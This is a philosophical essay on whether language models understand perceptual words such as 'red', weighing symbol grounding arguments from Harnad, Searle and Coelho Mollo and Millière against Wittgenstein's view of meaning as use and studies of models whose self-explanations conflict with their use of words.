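# Do language models understand perceptual words when their use and their self-explanations disagree?

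## What it is to use, explain and understand a perceptual word

Perceptual words, such as "red", "loud", "bitter", "musty" and "smooth", describe qualities known through the senses. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these words often, mostly where a person would, and explain them when asked. But a model's explanation of "red" can conflict with how it applies the word, and researchers disagree about whether a model that behaves this way understands the word.

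Words are perceptual to different degrees, which psychologists have measured. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) reports ratings for 39,707 English words and short phrases. Raters scored how much they experienced each concept by seeing, hearing, touching, smelling or tasting it, or as a sensation inside the body, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("greatly"). "Account" scores low on every sense, "echo" scores high on one, and "liquid" scores high on several. Any concept that people experience strongly through the senses can score high, including concepts of things and events. Perceptual words are a narrower group because they name the qualities that people sense, such as "loud", rather than the things or events that have those qualities, such as "echo".

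Perceptual words are the hard case for a machine because their meaning seems tied to experience. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, imagines a being that thinks but has never had any senses. He sees no obvious obstacle to its doing arithmetic or forming theories about what causes its own thoughts, but he thinks it could not fully possess the concepts *red*, *loud* and *painful*. If the being could also read and write, it might learn "red" from other people and use it knowledgeably in conversation. He thinks its understanding would still be partial, because it would depend on speakers who can see. People often depend on one another in this way. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recall Hilary Putnam's example of a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech but uses "elm" correctly because the community has experts who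 can.

Chalmers compares his imaginary being to Mary, a character the philosopher Frank Jackson invented in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room. In Jackson's telling, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, she acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes and use terms like "red". Then she leaves the room, sees a red tomato and learns what it is like to see red, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical. The case also matters for perceptual words, because Mary knows a great deal about how people use "red" and still seems to lack something. It is an open question whether what she lacks is part of the word's meaning.

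### How a model learns such a word

A text-only model, which is a language model trained on text alone, learns "red" by predicting what comes next in a text. The training program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model gives every possible next token a probability. The penalty is the surprisal, −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. As *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains, surprisal falls to zero as *P* approaches 1 and grows without limit as *P* approaches 0. Suppose the text runs "the tomatoes were ripe and" and the next word is "red". With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 3 bits if the model gave "red" a probability of 1/8, and 1 bit if it gave "red" a probability of 1/2. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty.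 Throughout training, the model receives nothing red, only text in which "red" appears near words such as "tomatoes", "blood", "stop lights" and "scarlet".

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that people too can acquire a concept from language alone, for instance from which words occur together, as well as by seeing or tasting. How much about colour can be learned this way is partly an empirical question. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that the arrangement of colour terms in text-only models partly matched human colour space, a map of how similar colours look to people.

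Text is an odd record of how things look, though. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) repeats an observation by Baroni, who searched Google in January 2015 and got about 3,500 hits for "brown violins" and more than 5,500 for "blue violins". Writers seldom mention a colour that readers already expect. A model could presumably still infer that violins are brown, but only indirectly, from sentences about wood and varnish.

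A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. Xie and Alanwar explain that most such systems convert the image into tokens and then pass them to a language model. When someone uploads a photograph of a scarf and asks what colour it is, the model receives the photograph and the question in one sequence and predicts an answer from both. Leading models now work this way. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested five such models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on coloured drawings.

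That weakens the objection that a language model has never had contact with anything red, but it doesn't settle whether the model sees. Chalmers distinguishes several things people may mean by a sense: input from the environment, a picture-like form of representation, and sensory experience. An image file clearly supplies the input. It is usually digital, so it may not count as picture-like. Whether the model has any sensory experience of the image depends partly on whether language models are conscious at all.

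### Applying the word, explaining it, having the experience

Using a word competently means applying it, and drawing inferences with it, in ways that other speakers accept as correct. For example, a woman in a shop holds up a scarf and asks her friend, "Is this scarf green?" He says yes, and adds that it will clash with her orange coat. His first remark applies the word to the scarf, and his second draws an inference with it. The standard allows different answers in borderline cases. If the scarf is teal, some people will say "green" and others "blue", and neither answer counts as a mistake.

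Suppose she now asks what he means by "green", or why he didn't say "blue". Answering takes a different ability, because he has to say something about the word or his own use of it. There is also the way the scarf looks to him, which he could have experienced as a baby, before he knew any colour words.

Someone can have any of these without the others. Many people can sort green scarves from blue ones without knowing how they do it. Lupyan (2025) makes a similar point about grammar in *Large language models have learned to use language*. His five-year-old is a highly competent speaker but cannot say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Mary is the reverse case. She could explain green in detail, and with an instrument that reads wavelengths she could even answer the question about the scarf, without having seen the colour.

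A text-only model cannot look at the scarf, but it can reason from a description such as "it's the colour of moss". Testing whether it uses a perceptual word competently is therefore mostly a test of its inferences. A vision-language model can answer from a photograph, and researchers can compare its answers with those of people who look at the same picture.

### What counts as a self-explanation

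A self-explanation is what a speaker or model says about what a word means or why they applied it. It may be a definition, a stated rule or a reason for one answer, and each needs a different check.

A definition gives a word's general meaning, for example that green is the colour of grass and lies between blue and yellow in the spectrum. Other speakers can check whether the definition is right and whether the person who gave it goes on to use the word accordingly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) made both checks in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts and graded the definitions. Then they tested whether the same models could recognise examples of each concept, produce new ones, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

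A stated rule is a condition that a speaker, whether a person or a model, reports following when applying a word, such as "green if at least half of it is green". Nemitz and colleagues asked people and models what share of an object's pixels must have a colour before the object gets that colour's name. No threshold is correct, so the stated rule can only be fairly compared with the speaker's own answers. If the stated threshold is *X* per cent and a drawing is *Y* per cent coloured, the speaker follows the rule by naming the colour when *Y* ≥ *X* and answering "white" when *Y* < *X*.

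A reason explains a single answer, as in "I said green because it looked like moss." Stanford University (2025) reported on an experiment in which people and a language model chose colours to go with words, including a colour for the opposite of "math", and then explained their choices. The people were more likely than the model to describe strategies that drew on the body, and the painters among them were the most likely to do so. Reasons are the hardest self-explanations to check, because a reason may be a good one for the answer without having helped produce it.

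Researchers call a self-explanation faithful when it agrees with the behaviour or process it is meant to describe. Faithfulness is separate from correctness. If someone says he calls a scarf green only when 90 per cent of it is green, and he sticks to that rule, his explanation is faithful even though the rule is eccentric. If a model recites a dictionary definition of "green" but applies the word differently, the definition is correct but unfaithful to the model's own use.

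### Two rival arguments

The argument from use concludes that some language models do understand perceptual words.

1. Whatever uses a word competently, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, understands it.
2. Some language models use perceptual words competently in this way.
3. So those models understand perceptual words.

The argument from conflict comes to the opposite conclusion.

1. A speaker who understands a word gives self-explanations that agree with their use of it, unless something else gets in the way, such as a slip or a misjudgement of what is in front of them.
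2. Language models often give self-explanations of perceptual words that conflict with their use.
3. Nothing else that might get in the way explains these conflicts as well as a lack of understanding does.
4. So those models do not understand perceptual words.

The claim that competent use is enough for understanding is philosophical, and the evidence on it consists largely of cases. Lupyan writes "What counts is use!", though he means knowledge of a language as a whole and his examples are about grammar. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) presents a version derived from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which understanding is a capacity that speakers show by taking part competently in a shared practice with standards of correctness. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that understanding just is practical mastery.

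Queloz and Beckmann reply to Brandom that competence concerns how someone behaves, whereas understanding concerns how their mind is organised. Two students may get the same marks, one by rote and the other by grasping how the subject fits together, but only the second can be relied on when the questions change. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) similarly treats a speaker's use of language as fallible, indirect evidence of what goes on in their mind. For colour words, the most informative real cases are probably people born blind, who can use the words well without ever having seen a colour.

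Experiments can test whether models use perceptual words competently. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that 21 colour terms common to all the models it compared made up 67.7 per cent of their answers. This shows agreement among models, but competent use also requires agreement with people. Unusual cases matter most, since a model could get "red" right for strawberries just from having read about them. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared models' internal representations with a standard map of how colours look to people, and found a match that was often strongest in the middle layers and weaker towards the output. This is evidence about how the system is organised, which is what Queloz and Beckmann care about, more than about how well it uses the words.

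The argument from conflict starts from an expectation about people, so evidence for or against that expectation has to come from people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that humans misunderstand concepts in only a few, orderly ways. On their view, somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and somebody who defines a haiku correctly can be trusted to recognise one. Lupyan's five-year-old is only a partial counterexample, because the child has no explanation to give, rather than one that conflicts with what the child does. The more direct test is whether adults follow the rules they state.

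Researchers have measured how often models contradict themselves, but not all of the measurements concern perceptual words. Nemitz and colleagues did test perceptual words, and in one of their examples a model sets its threshold at half, describes an apple as mostly white, and calls it red. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time and then often failed to apply them, but their concepts came from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), which describes models that explain principles they cannot reliably carry out, is about symbolic computation and reasoning. Applying the last two results to "red" or "bitter" assumes that models handle perceptual words in much the same way as concepts like the haiku or sunk cost.

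*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) challenges the claim that no other explanation does as well. It argues that a failure shows that a system lacks some capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the system's having it. People with a sound capacity fail when they are distracted or overloaded, and models may fail because of incidental demands of the task. So it matters whether the model misjudged how much of the apple was red, which an experimenter can find out by asking it for an estimate. It also matters how the model produces its self-explanations. If the process that produces its explanation of "red" has little to do with the process by which it applies the word, a bad explanation may show only that the model describes its own processing poorly.

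Both empirical premises could be true. A model might use "red" competently and also explain it in ways that conflict with its use, in which case at least one of the arguments has another premise that is false. But a conflict alone doesn't show whether the use or the explanation is wrong. The model with the apple may have used the word as people do and stated a poor rule. Or people who look at the same drawing may call the apple white, in which case the model misused the word. Enough misuses like that would count against the claim that models use the word competently, whatever one thinks about self-explanations.

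## Whether words need a link to the senses

The argument from use leaves out how a speaker learned a word. Many critics of language models think this is its main fault, because a system trained only on words seems to have no way of getting from "red" to anything red. The worry is much older than the models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, when all their meaning seems to come from the people who read them. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it is about, other than further symbols.

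### Learning a language from its own dictionary

Harnad argued against the theory that the mind is a symbol system, which manipulates tokens by explicit rules based only on their shapes. A program can turn "2 + 2" into "4" this way. People interpret the tokens as numbers, but the program would run the same if nobody did.

He imagines someone who has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a string of characters, finds more characters, looks those up, and so on. A reader who knows no English would have the same problem with an English dictionary. If it defines "red" as the colour of rubies and "ruby" as a red gemstone, the reader can go back and forth between the two entries forever, unless they can connect "ruby" to a stone they have seen.

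Harnad thinks learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary is difficult, but possible, for an adult who already speaks another language. Codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts, but they draw on their own language, word frequencies and guesses about the likely subject matter. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone learning a first language. He adds in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary.

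A text-only model is roughly in the position the footnote describes, since it starts with no language and receives a vast amount of text. But Harnad does not prove that such a learner must fail. He argues from how hopeless the task looks, which may be a poor guide to what a program can extract from billions of sentences.

### A remedy, worked through for "red"

Harnad's solution is to build language up from the senses. He starts with the abilities to discriminate, which means judging whether two things are the same or different and how different they are, and to identify, which means naming a thing as a member of a category. Someone can discriminate two shades of red without having a word for either.

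To discriminate, a system needs what he calls iconic representations, which are internal copies that preserve the shape of the pattern an object casts on the sense organs. When light from a tomato and a carrot falls on the retina, the system can compare the two icons and register how much they differ. It could also find in this way that the tomato is closer in colour to a brick than to a lime.

The system can't identify red things from icons alone, because icons vary and blend into one another. A glossy tomato in sunlight casts a different pattern from a dull one in shade, and the spectrum has no gap between red and orange. So the system also needs categorical representations, which keep only the features of an icon that reliably distinguish members of a category from things the system might confuse with them. A categorical representation of red would leave out size, shape and gloss, and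 keep whatever distinguishes red from orange, pink and brown.

Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn this filter from examples and correction. A child calls a carrot red, a parent says "No, orange", and the child's brain adjusts the connections that led to the wrong name. Human colour vision may make this learning easier. Harnad cites evidence that people can more readily tell apart two shades from different colour categories than two from the same category, even when the physical difference is the same.

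At this point the system can sort things by colour, but Harnad doesn't think its "red" means anything yet. An icon of a tomato doesn't mean "tomato", just as a camera's image of one doesn't, and a system that always produces "red" in front of red things has only a set of labels. The labels gain meaning when the system combines them into propositions. Harnad's example is "zebra", which he builds from "horse" and "stripes". Similarly, a person who can identify gemstones and red things, but has never seen a ruby, could recognise one from the definition "red gemstone", because "ruby" inherits its grounding from "red" and "gemstone".

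Harnad's behavioural test is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He concedes that a system could pass and still lack subjective meaning, so passing wouldn't settle whether red looks like anything to it.

Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, a blog post, estimates that a learner needs to ground only around 1,000 words directly in the senses and could reach every other word in a dictionary through definitions. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), a dialogue with a chatbot, he describes the smallest sufficient set with a term from graph theory, the minimal feedback vertex set. If an arrow runs from each word to every word it helps to define, definitions that depend on each other, like those of "red" and "ruby", form a circle. The set must contain at least one word from every circle. Once the learner has grounded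 those words directly, definitions can supply the rest, each using only words already learned.

Grounding either "red" or "ruby" would break the circle between their definitions, but it matters which sense the learner uses. Someone who knows rubies by sight can work out from the dictionary which colour "red" names, while someone who knows them only by touch, as small hard stones with flat faces, can recite the same definition and still be unable to pick out a red scarf. So the figure of 1,000 estimates how many words a learner must ground directly so that all the others can be defined. It doesn't show that a definition is enough for a word like "red". Harnad seems to accept less than sight here, since he says that people born blind can learn from what sighted people tell them by relying on words they have grounded in their own experience.

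### The Chinese Room and the octopus

Harnad presented his dictionary alongside an older thought experiment, the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing by hand what a computer does when it answers questions in Chinese. He receives strings of characters, follows rules based only on their shapes, and returns strings that nobody could distinguish from a Chinese speaker's replies.

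1. If running a program were enough for a computer to understand Chinese, then anyone who carried out the same program by hand would understand Chinese too.
2. Searle could carry out the program by hand without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for a computer to understand Chinese.

The critics' best reply is to the first premise. Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and whatever records he keeps, and a part needn't understand what the whole understands, just as no single brain cell understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. His critics can respond that the program he had memorised might understand Chinese even though he didn't. Searle needs a reason other than his own ignorance of Chinese to rule out this odd-sounding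 possibility. But the critics have no proof that any program does understand, so neither side has a clear advantage.

Even if the whole system did understand something, it would still be unclear how its character for red came to be about red rather than some other colour. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) separate these questions in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They point out that Searle was asking about understanding, whereas Harnad was asking how a system's symbols could be meaningful in themselves, whether or not the system understood them.

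In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised a version for language models, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself.

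1. The octopus learns only from the signals and the patterns among them.
2. What a signal means depends on its relation to something else, such as a thing in the world or what the sender intended to get across.
3. The patterns among the signals don't determine that relation.
4. So the octopus cannot learn what the signals mean, and neither can a model trained on text alone.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be detected when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. It would fail to give a suitable answer because it had never perceived the objects involved. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose instead that the castaways might never notice the switch. Good answers then can't refute the argument, but it also no longer predicts any failure in the use of words.

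The premise about patterns is the most open to objection. The castaways send "red" in messages about ripe fruit, sunsets and blood because those things are red, so the patterns in their messages carry information about the islands. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that form and meaning are much harder to separate than Bender and Koller suppose.

This reply is limited, because an octopus that knew only how the words were arranged could fit that arrangement to many different sets of qualities. The patterns may show that "orange" lies between "red" and "yellow", but "warm" lies between "hot" and "cool" in much the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a match between structures cannot by itself make a word refer to anything, since such matches are easy to find. They look to the history of the text and of the model's training for what else is needed.

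### Reference without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière think researchers have confused five kinds of grounding. Each connects a word such as "red" to something different.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "red" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Red things, or the colour itself, out in the world |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own sensory representations of red |
| Relational | Other words, such as "colour" and "scarlet" |
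| Communicative | What another speaker means by "red", as when two people settle whether a shade counts |
| Epistemic | A store of information about red |

Harnad's remedy is sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that it connects "red" to another representation inside the system, which leaves open how that representation comes to be about anything. An inner image of red might be about red because it resembles red things, but then the resemblance provides the link to the world, and how it does so still needs explaining. They raise similar objections to relational, communicative and epistemic grounding. They conclude that a model needs referential grounding, because only that kind connects its representations to things outside the system.

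Harnad replies in his blog post that he was talking about reference all along. For him, a word's connection to the world is the speaker's ability to recognise and manipulate the things it refers to. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the connection depends on the system's history. In a later blog post about the 2026 final version of their paper, they set two conditions. Some state of the system must carry information about the thing in question, and evolution, learning or training must have selected that state because the information helped. They require selection because it makes error possible. A state selected for carrying information can fail to do so and thus misrepresent the world, whereas smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it.

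A text-only chatbot's internal state for "red" can carry information about redness through a long chain, because the people who wrote its training text had seen red things or heard about them from others. People also often refer to things through long chains. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it.

They rely mainly on fine-tuning for selection. After a model's initial training, developers have people rank its answers, partly for truthfulness, and train a second program to predict the rankings. The developers then adjust the model towards answers that this program scores highly. If the model writes that ripe strawberries are blue, people rank that answer lower. States that help the model produce true answers about strawberries tend to survive, and what strawberries are like determines which answers are true.

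None of this requires a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that rich sensory data wouldn't be enough for reference. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect "red" with much sensory detail, but it would still learn from records of other people's contact with the world, as a text-only model does. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, which Coelho Mollo and Millière treat as a difference of degree. Connecting a language model to a robot may not help either. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot carries out, but the language model was not trained on whether the robot succeeded.

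The appeal to fine-tuning is the most doubtful part of the case. Raters reward what they believe, and a rater who is wrong about the colour of violins will reward a wrong answer. One could answer that evolution selects imperfectly too. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, and they still count the animals as representing predators. A harder objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment under the blog post, pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple feedback controller, such as one that holds an oven at a set temperature, because those states guide successful behaviour. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but holds that the problem is still unsolved.

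Coelho Mollo and Millière need not worry about simple devices, because they don't claim that language models understand anything. They say that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. If their view is right, a chatbot's "red" may refer to red without the chatbot understanding the word.

### Partial and borrowed grounding

The philosopher Holger Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, draws the bolder conclusion that language models understand language "at least in an elementary sense". He thinks grounding comes in degrees and has three dimensions. Roughly, functional grounding depends on a word's role alongside other words, social grounding on the system's part in a community of speakers, and causal grounding on its connection with things. He rates language models as decent on the functional dimension, weak on the social one and only indirectly connected on the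 causal one. He says his strongest evidence is that they develop world models, or internal representations of how the world is arranged.

Lyre also challenges the view that a model could behave as if its words had meaning when they had none. Philosophers imagine beings that act exactly like people but have no experiences, and they can say that experience makes no difference to behaviour. Lyre argues that nobody can say this about meaning, because we usually suppose that a mind has meaningful states in order to explain its behaviour. The challenge is fair, but Lyre himself accepts that quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. One of his examples is an imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a stored table. So a model's behaviour alone cannot show that its words have meaning.

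A graded view suits perceptual words because it leaves room for the partial understanding of "red" that Chalmers describes. However, Lyre sets conscious experience aside, saying there is little sign that it plays a role in grounding. This simplification is reasonable for "uranium", but for "red" it assumes an answer to one of the main questions in dispute.

Perhaps models do well without any grounding of their own because they rely on people's. In 2025 Luciano Floridi and colleagues argued that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by working on text that people have already grounded. On this view, a chatbot's advice about which red scarf to buy would be useful because the people who wrote its training text could see red and the customer can too. Harnad argues similarly in his dialogue with DeepSeek, comparing language models to dictionaries, which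 are ungrounded tools for a grounded user.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's words get their reference from people, but they think this explains how the words came to refer and is no reason to deny that they do. A correspondent of Harnad's suggested that models are grounded indirectly through other people's experience, much as blind people are when they learn about colour. Harnad agreed that words can pass grounding on, but only to someone who already has some. The speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech has at least seen trees, while a text-only model has no grounding of its own.

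Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they don't think it prevents reference. Harnad thinks it does, because a chain of dictionary definitions has to end somewhere. They answer that the chain ends in the experience of the people who wrote the text, and that the model needn't contain that end itself. This seems enough for reference. It is less convincing for understanding, because the case for saying that Mary doesn't fully understand "red" is that the relevant experience is other people's.

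### What a camera changes

Leading models now accept photographs, so they are no longer quite like the learner with the dictionary. Whether this gives them what Harnad asked for depends on which part of his remedy we consider.

A digital photograph is a reasonable candidate for an icon. Each pixel records amounts of red, green and blue light, and the numbers shift gradually as a tomato ripens. The words "green" and "red" have no such relation to each other or to the tomato. Harnad holds that the resemblance between an icon and its object is a physical fact, not a matter of interpretation. He measures it by how fully one could reconstruct the object's pattern from the icon. A photograph taken in good light does fairly well by that measure, at least for colour.

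The image encoder, the part of a model that turns pixels into lists of numbers, looks like Harnad's filter. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how CLIP, a system from 2021, learned from captioned images. In each batch, training raised the similarity between the numbers for an image and those for its own caption, and lowered the similarity between mismatched pairs. If captions mention "red" more often when the pictured object is red, training favours keeping whatever in the pixels predicts the word. This is close to Harnad's proposal of a neural network that receives icons together with feedback about their names. But captions provide poor feedback. Since writers seldom mention a colour that readers expect, an encoder might also learn to connect "red" with strawberries, whatever colour they are in the picture.

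Harnad also requires a system to combine its labels into propositions, which language models plainly can do. So a vision-language model that discriminated colours well and named them correctly on unfamiliar objects would have a fairly strong claim to meet his 1990 conditions for "red". Experiments can test whether a system meets these conditions, because they concern what it can do.

Searle argued in 1980 that even if some of the symbols in his Chinese room came from a television camera, the man inside would still be shuffling symbols he didn't understand. Harnad's distinction between symbols and icons partly answers this, because a pixel's value depends on the light in a way that a character's shape doesn't depend on what it stands for. But Harnad doesn't apply the distinction consistently to neural networks. In 1990 he wrote that they are not symbol systems and that they escape the grounding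 problem as long as they aren't meant to be. In 2023 he replied to Coelho Mollo and Millière that the vectors inside a language model are symbols too, and that a speaker needs "a direct analog connection" between words and things. His remarks therefore conflict on whether an image encoder, which is a neural network that computes with vectors, could help ground words.

Harnad wrote in 2023 that no future version of ChatGPT would be grounded if it dealt only in words, but that a language model would "have a shot" if it were also an autonomous robot that learned to recognise and handle things. In the DeepSeek dialogue he says that understanding can come only from this kind of grounding, and he sets the standard as performance indistinguishable from a person's, both in conversation and in dealing with the world. He also suggests that sentience may be necessary. When the chatbot proposed a hybrid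 of language model and robot, he called "hybrid" a weasel word and said the proposal amounted to a robot toddler armed with a dictionary. A language model with an image encoder attached presumably falls well short of his standard.

The case for requiring a body seems weakest for colour words, however. In the same dialogue, Harnad describes a category as a set of things that we have to treat in one way and not another, and he counts naming them correctly as one way of treating them. People can also grasp a cup and drink from it, but there is little to do with a colour besides picking it out, matching it and naming it, and a camera is enough for that. "Smooth" and "heavy" are different, because people usually judge smoothness by moving a hand over a surface and weight by lifting. A camera also can't detect whether something is loud or bitter. Even if image input grounds colour words, it doesn't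 help ground most other perceptual words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that CLIP's words refer to anything in the world, because they see nothing in its training that gives it the function of being accurate about the world. They consider a text-only chatbot fine-tuned for truthfulness a better candidate. This is hard to accept for "red", because the colour of a scarf affects whether a caption about a red scarf fits a photograph at least as directly as it affects a rater's opinion of a sentence. The two argue more generally that pixels are not enough without the right learning history. They allow that models which take images can have such a history, and they now regard robots whose training links perception, action and success as the most interesting cases.

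### What grounding predicts about self-explanations

Definitions should be the easiest self-explanations for an ungrounded system to produce. The dictionary contains a correct definition of "red", and someone who learned only from the dictionary could repeat it without ever learning what red is. So anyone who shares Harnad's view should expect text-only models to define perceptual words well, and shouldn't take good definitions as evidence of understanding.

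A vision-language model's good definition of a word may also have little to do with how the model applies it, because the model can learn to define "red" from text and learn much of its ability to recognise red from images. Harnad's ideal system first learns to recognise and name things, then builds definitions from those names, so its definitions should fit what it picks out. If Harnad is right about the order, a model that learned this way should contradict itself less than one whose developers added image input to a finished language model.

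Coelho Mollo and Millière raise another possibility, that a model's internal states might have content that doesn't match human concepts. The state that leads a model to answer "red" could track something slightly different from what people call red. The model's explanations, learned from human writing, would still describe the human concept. They would then conflict with how the model used the word, even though the word, as the model used it, referred to something.

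Harnad gives reasons to expect that even fully grounded speakers will state inaccurate rules for using their words. In his remedy, a trained filter identifies red things by their sensory features and contains no sentence such as "red if at least half of it is red". He borrows Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the rule isn't written anywhere inside it. Harnad also says that introspection is not the way to find the features people use to categorise things. If so, a person may recognise red well and still be wrong about which features they use. Lyre lists self-explanations among five ways to test whether a system's words have meaning, but warns that the tester must assume from the start that the explanations are trustworthy.

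In a footnote, however, Harnad describes programs that discuss a scene intelligently and then turn out not to know that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He says people don't have such lapses, and he takes them as a symptom of missing grounding. This diagnosis depends on people not sharing the lapse. It therefore applies to the model that broke its own rule when it called an apple red only if people who look at the same apple break their own rules less often.

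## Meaning as use

Harnad disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about what connects "red" to red things, but they all think the word needs some such connection. The use theory of meaning instead holds that a word's meaning consists in how speakers use it in a shared practice, so someone who can use "red" as other speakers do has learned what it means. The best-known statement of this idea is in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

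Wittgenstein counts much more as "use" than producing words in the right order, so the theory may support the argument from use less than it seems to. He also treats explaining a word as part of using it, which may help the argument from conflict instead.

### Five red apples

In the opening remark of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines sending someone shopping with a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens a drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" in a table and finds a colour sample beside it. Then he counts to five and takes out one matching apple at each number. An imaginary questioner asks what "five" means. Wittgenstein replies that this was not in question, only how the word is used.

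Wittgenstein thinks that only some words stand for objects, as a name stands for a person, while the questioner assumes that all words do. He compares words to the tools in a toolbox. Someone could insist that all tools modify something, but they would have to say that a ruler modifies our knowledge of a thing's length, and they would gain nothing by saying so.

In §43, Wittgenstein famously writes that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language" for a large class of cases in which we employ the word "meaning", "though not for all". People often drop that qualification, and he doesn't list the exceptions. Translations also differ on the verb. The standard English version says we can "define" meaning this way, while the translation in Art and Popular Culture's *Philosophical Investigations* uses "explained", which is closer to the German *erklären*.

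Hacker (2012), in *Two Conceptions of Language*, goes further and denies that Wittgenstein held a use theory of meaning at all. On Hacker's reading, Wittgenstein was describing language as a human practice with standards of correctness, which the slogan "meaning is use" doesn't sum up. The label "use theory" probably fits later philosophers better than him. But De Queiroz (2025), in *Meaning as Use, Application, Employment, Purpose, Usefulness*, traces Wittgenstein's interest in the connection between meaning and use back to the wartime notebooks he began in 1914.

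Wittgenstein's notion of use includes more than words, which matters a great deal for language models. He calls a practice such as the shopkeeper's a language-game, meaning the words together with the actions that belong to them. He also thinks it most natural to count colour samples among the instruments of the language. He imagines that a piece of sepia in a sealed case in Paris sets the standard for "sepia", as the standard metre did for length. People rarely consult a sample before fetching a red flower, but they do when they need to match a particular shade of paint.

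The use of "red" includes sorting, matching and fetching red things, as well as talking about red. A text-only model learns from a record of the talk, which leaves out most of those other activities. A use theorist can therefore share some of Harnad's doubts about such a model without believing that words need grounding in the senses.

### A pupil who adds two

Past use of a word doesn't settle how to apply it next, so anyone who explains meaning by use has to say what makes the next application correct. Wittgenstein illustrates the difficulty with a pupil learning to write series of numbers. At the order "+2" the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and his teacher tests him up to 1000. Then he continues with 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way.

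The teacher's rule was f(n) = n + 2 for every n. The pupil seems to follow a different rule, g, where g(n) = n + 2 when n is below 1000, n + 4 from 1000 up to 2000, n + 6 from 2000 up to 3000, and so on. The two rules agree on every number in the tests. The teacher can add that he wanted the pupil to skip one number each time, but the pupil may interpret those words in his own way too.

The same thing could happen with "red". A child who learns the word from tomatoes, fire engines and a jumper may have learned what adults mean by it, or may have learned a word that covers both red things and plums. Nobody can tell which until the child has to say whether a plum is red.

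In §201 Wittgenstein turns this into a paradox. If any action can be made to accord with a rule on some interpretation, it can also be made to conflict with the rule, and then the rule neither requires nor forbids anything. He answers that a person can grasp a rule without interpreting it. Training leads people to react to a rule in a certain way, and they show that they have grasped it by what they call obeying it and going against it in actual cases. Training alone would explain only what causes the reaction. Wittgenstein thinks there must also be a custom, since a person goes by a signpost only where signposts are regularly used.

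This limits how far speakers can explain their own use of a word. Suppose someone says that a thing is red if at least half of it is red. The rule uses the word "red" itself, and it doesn't settle whether an apple's stalk or a patch in shadow counts towards the half. The speaker could add more rules, but Wittgenstein says that his reasons will eventually give out and he will act without them. On this view, even a competent speaker will then have nothing to say except that this is how he uses the word.

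He also points out that a rule can play different roles in a game. A teacher may state it to a learner, or players may consult it as they play. In other games nobody states the rules and people learn by watching, but an observer can infer the rules from the play. Most people presumably learn "red" in roughly this way. Someone who then states a rule for "red" is describing their own use of the word, and they could describe it badly while using the word well.

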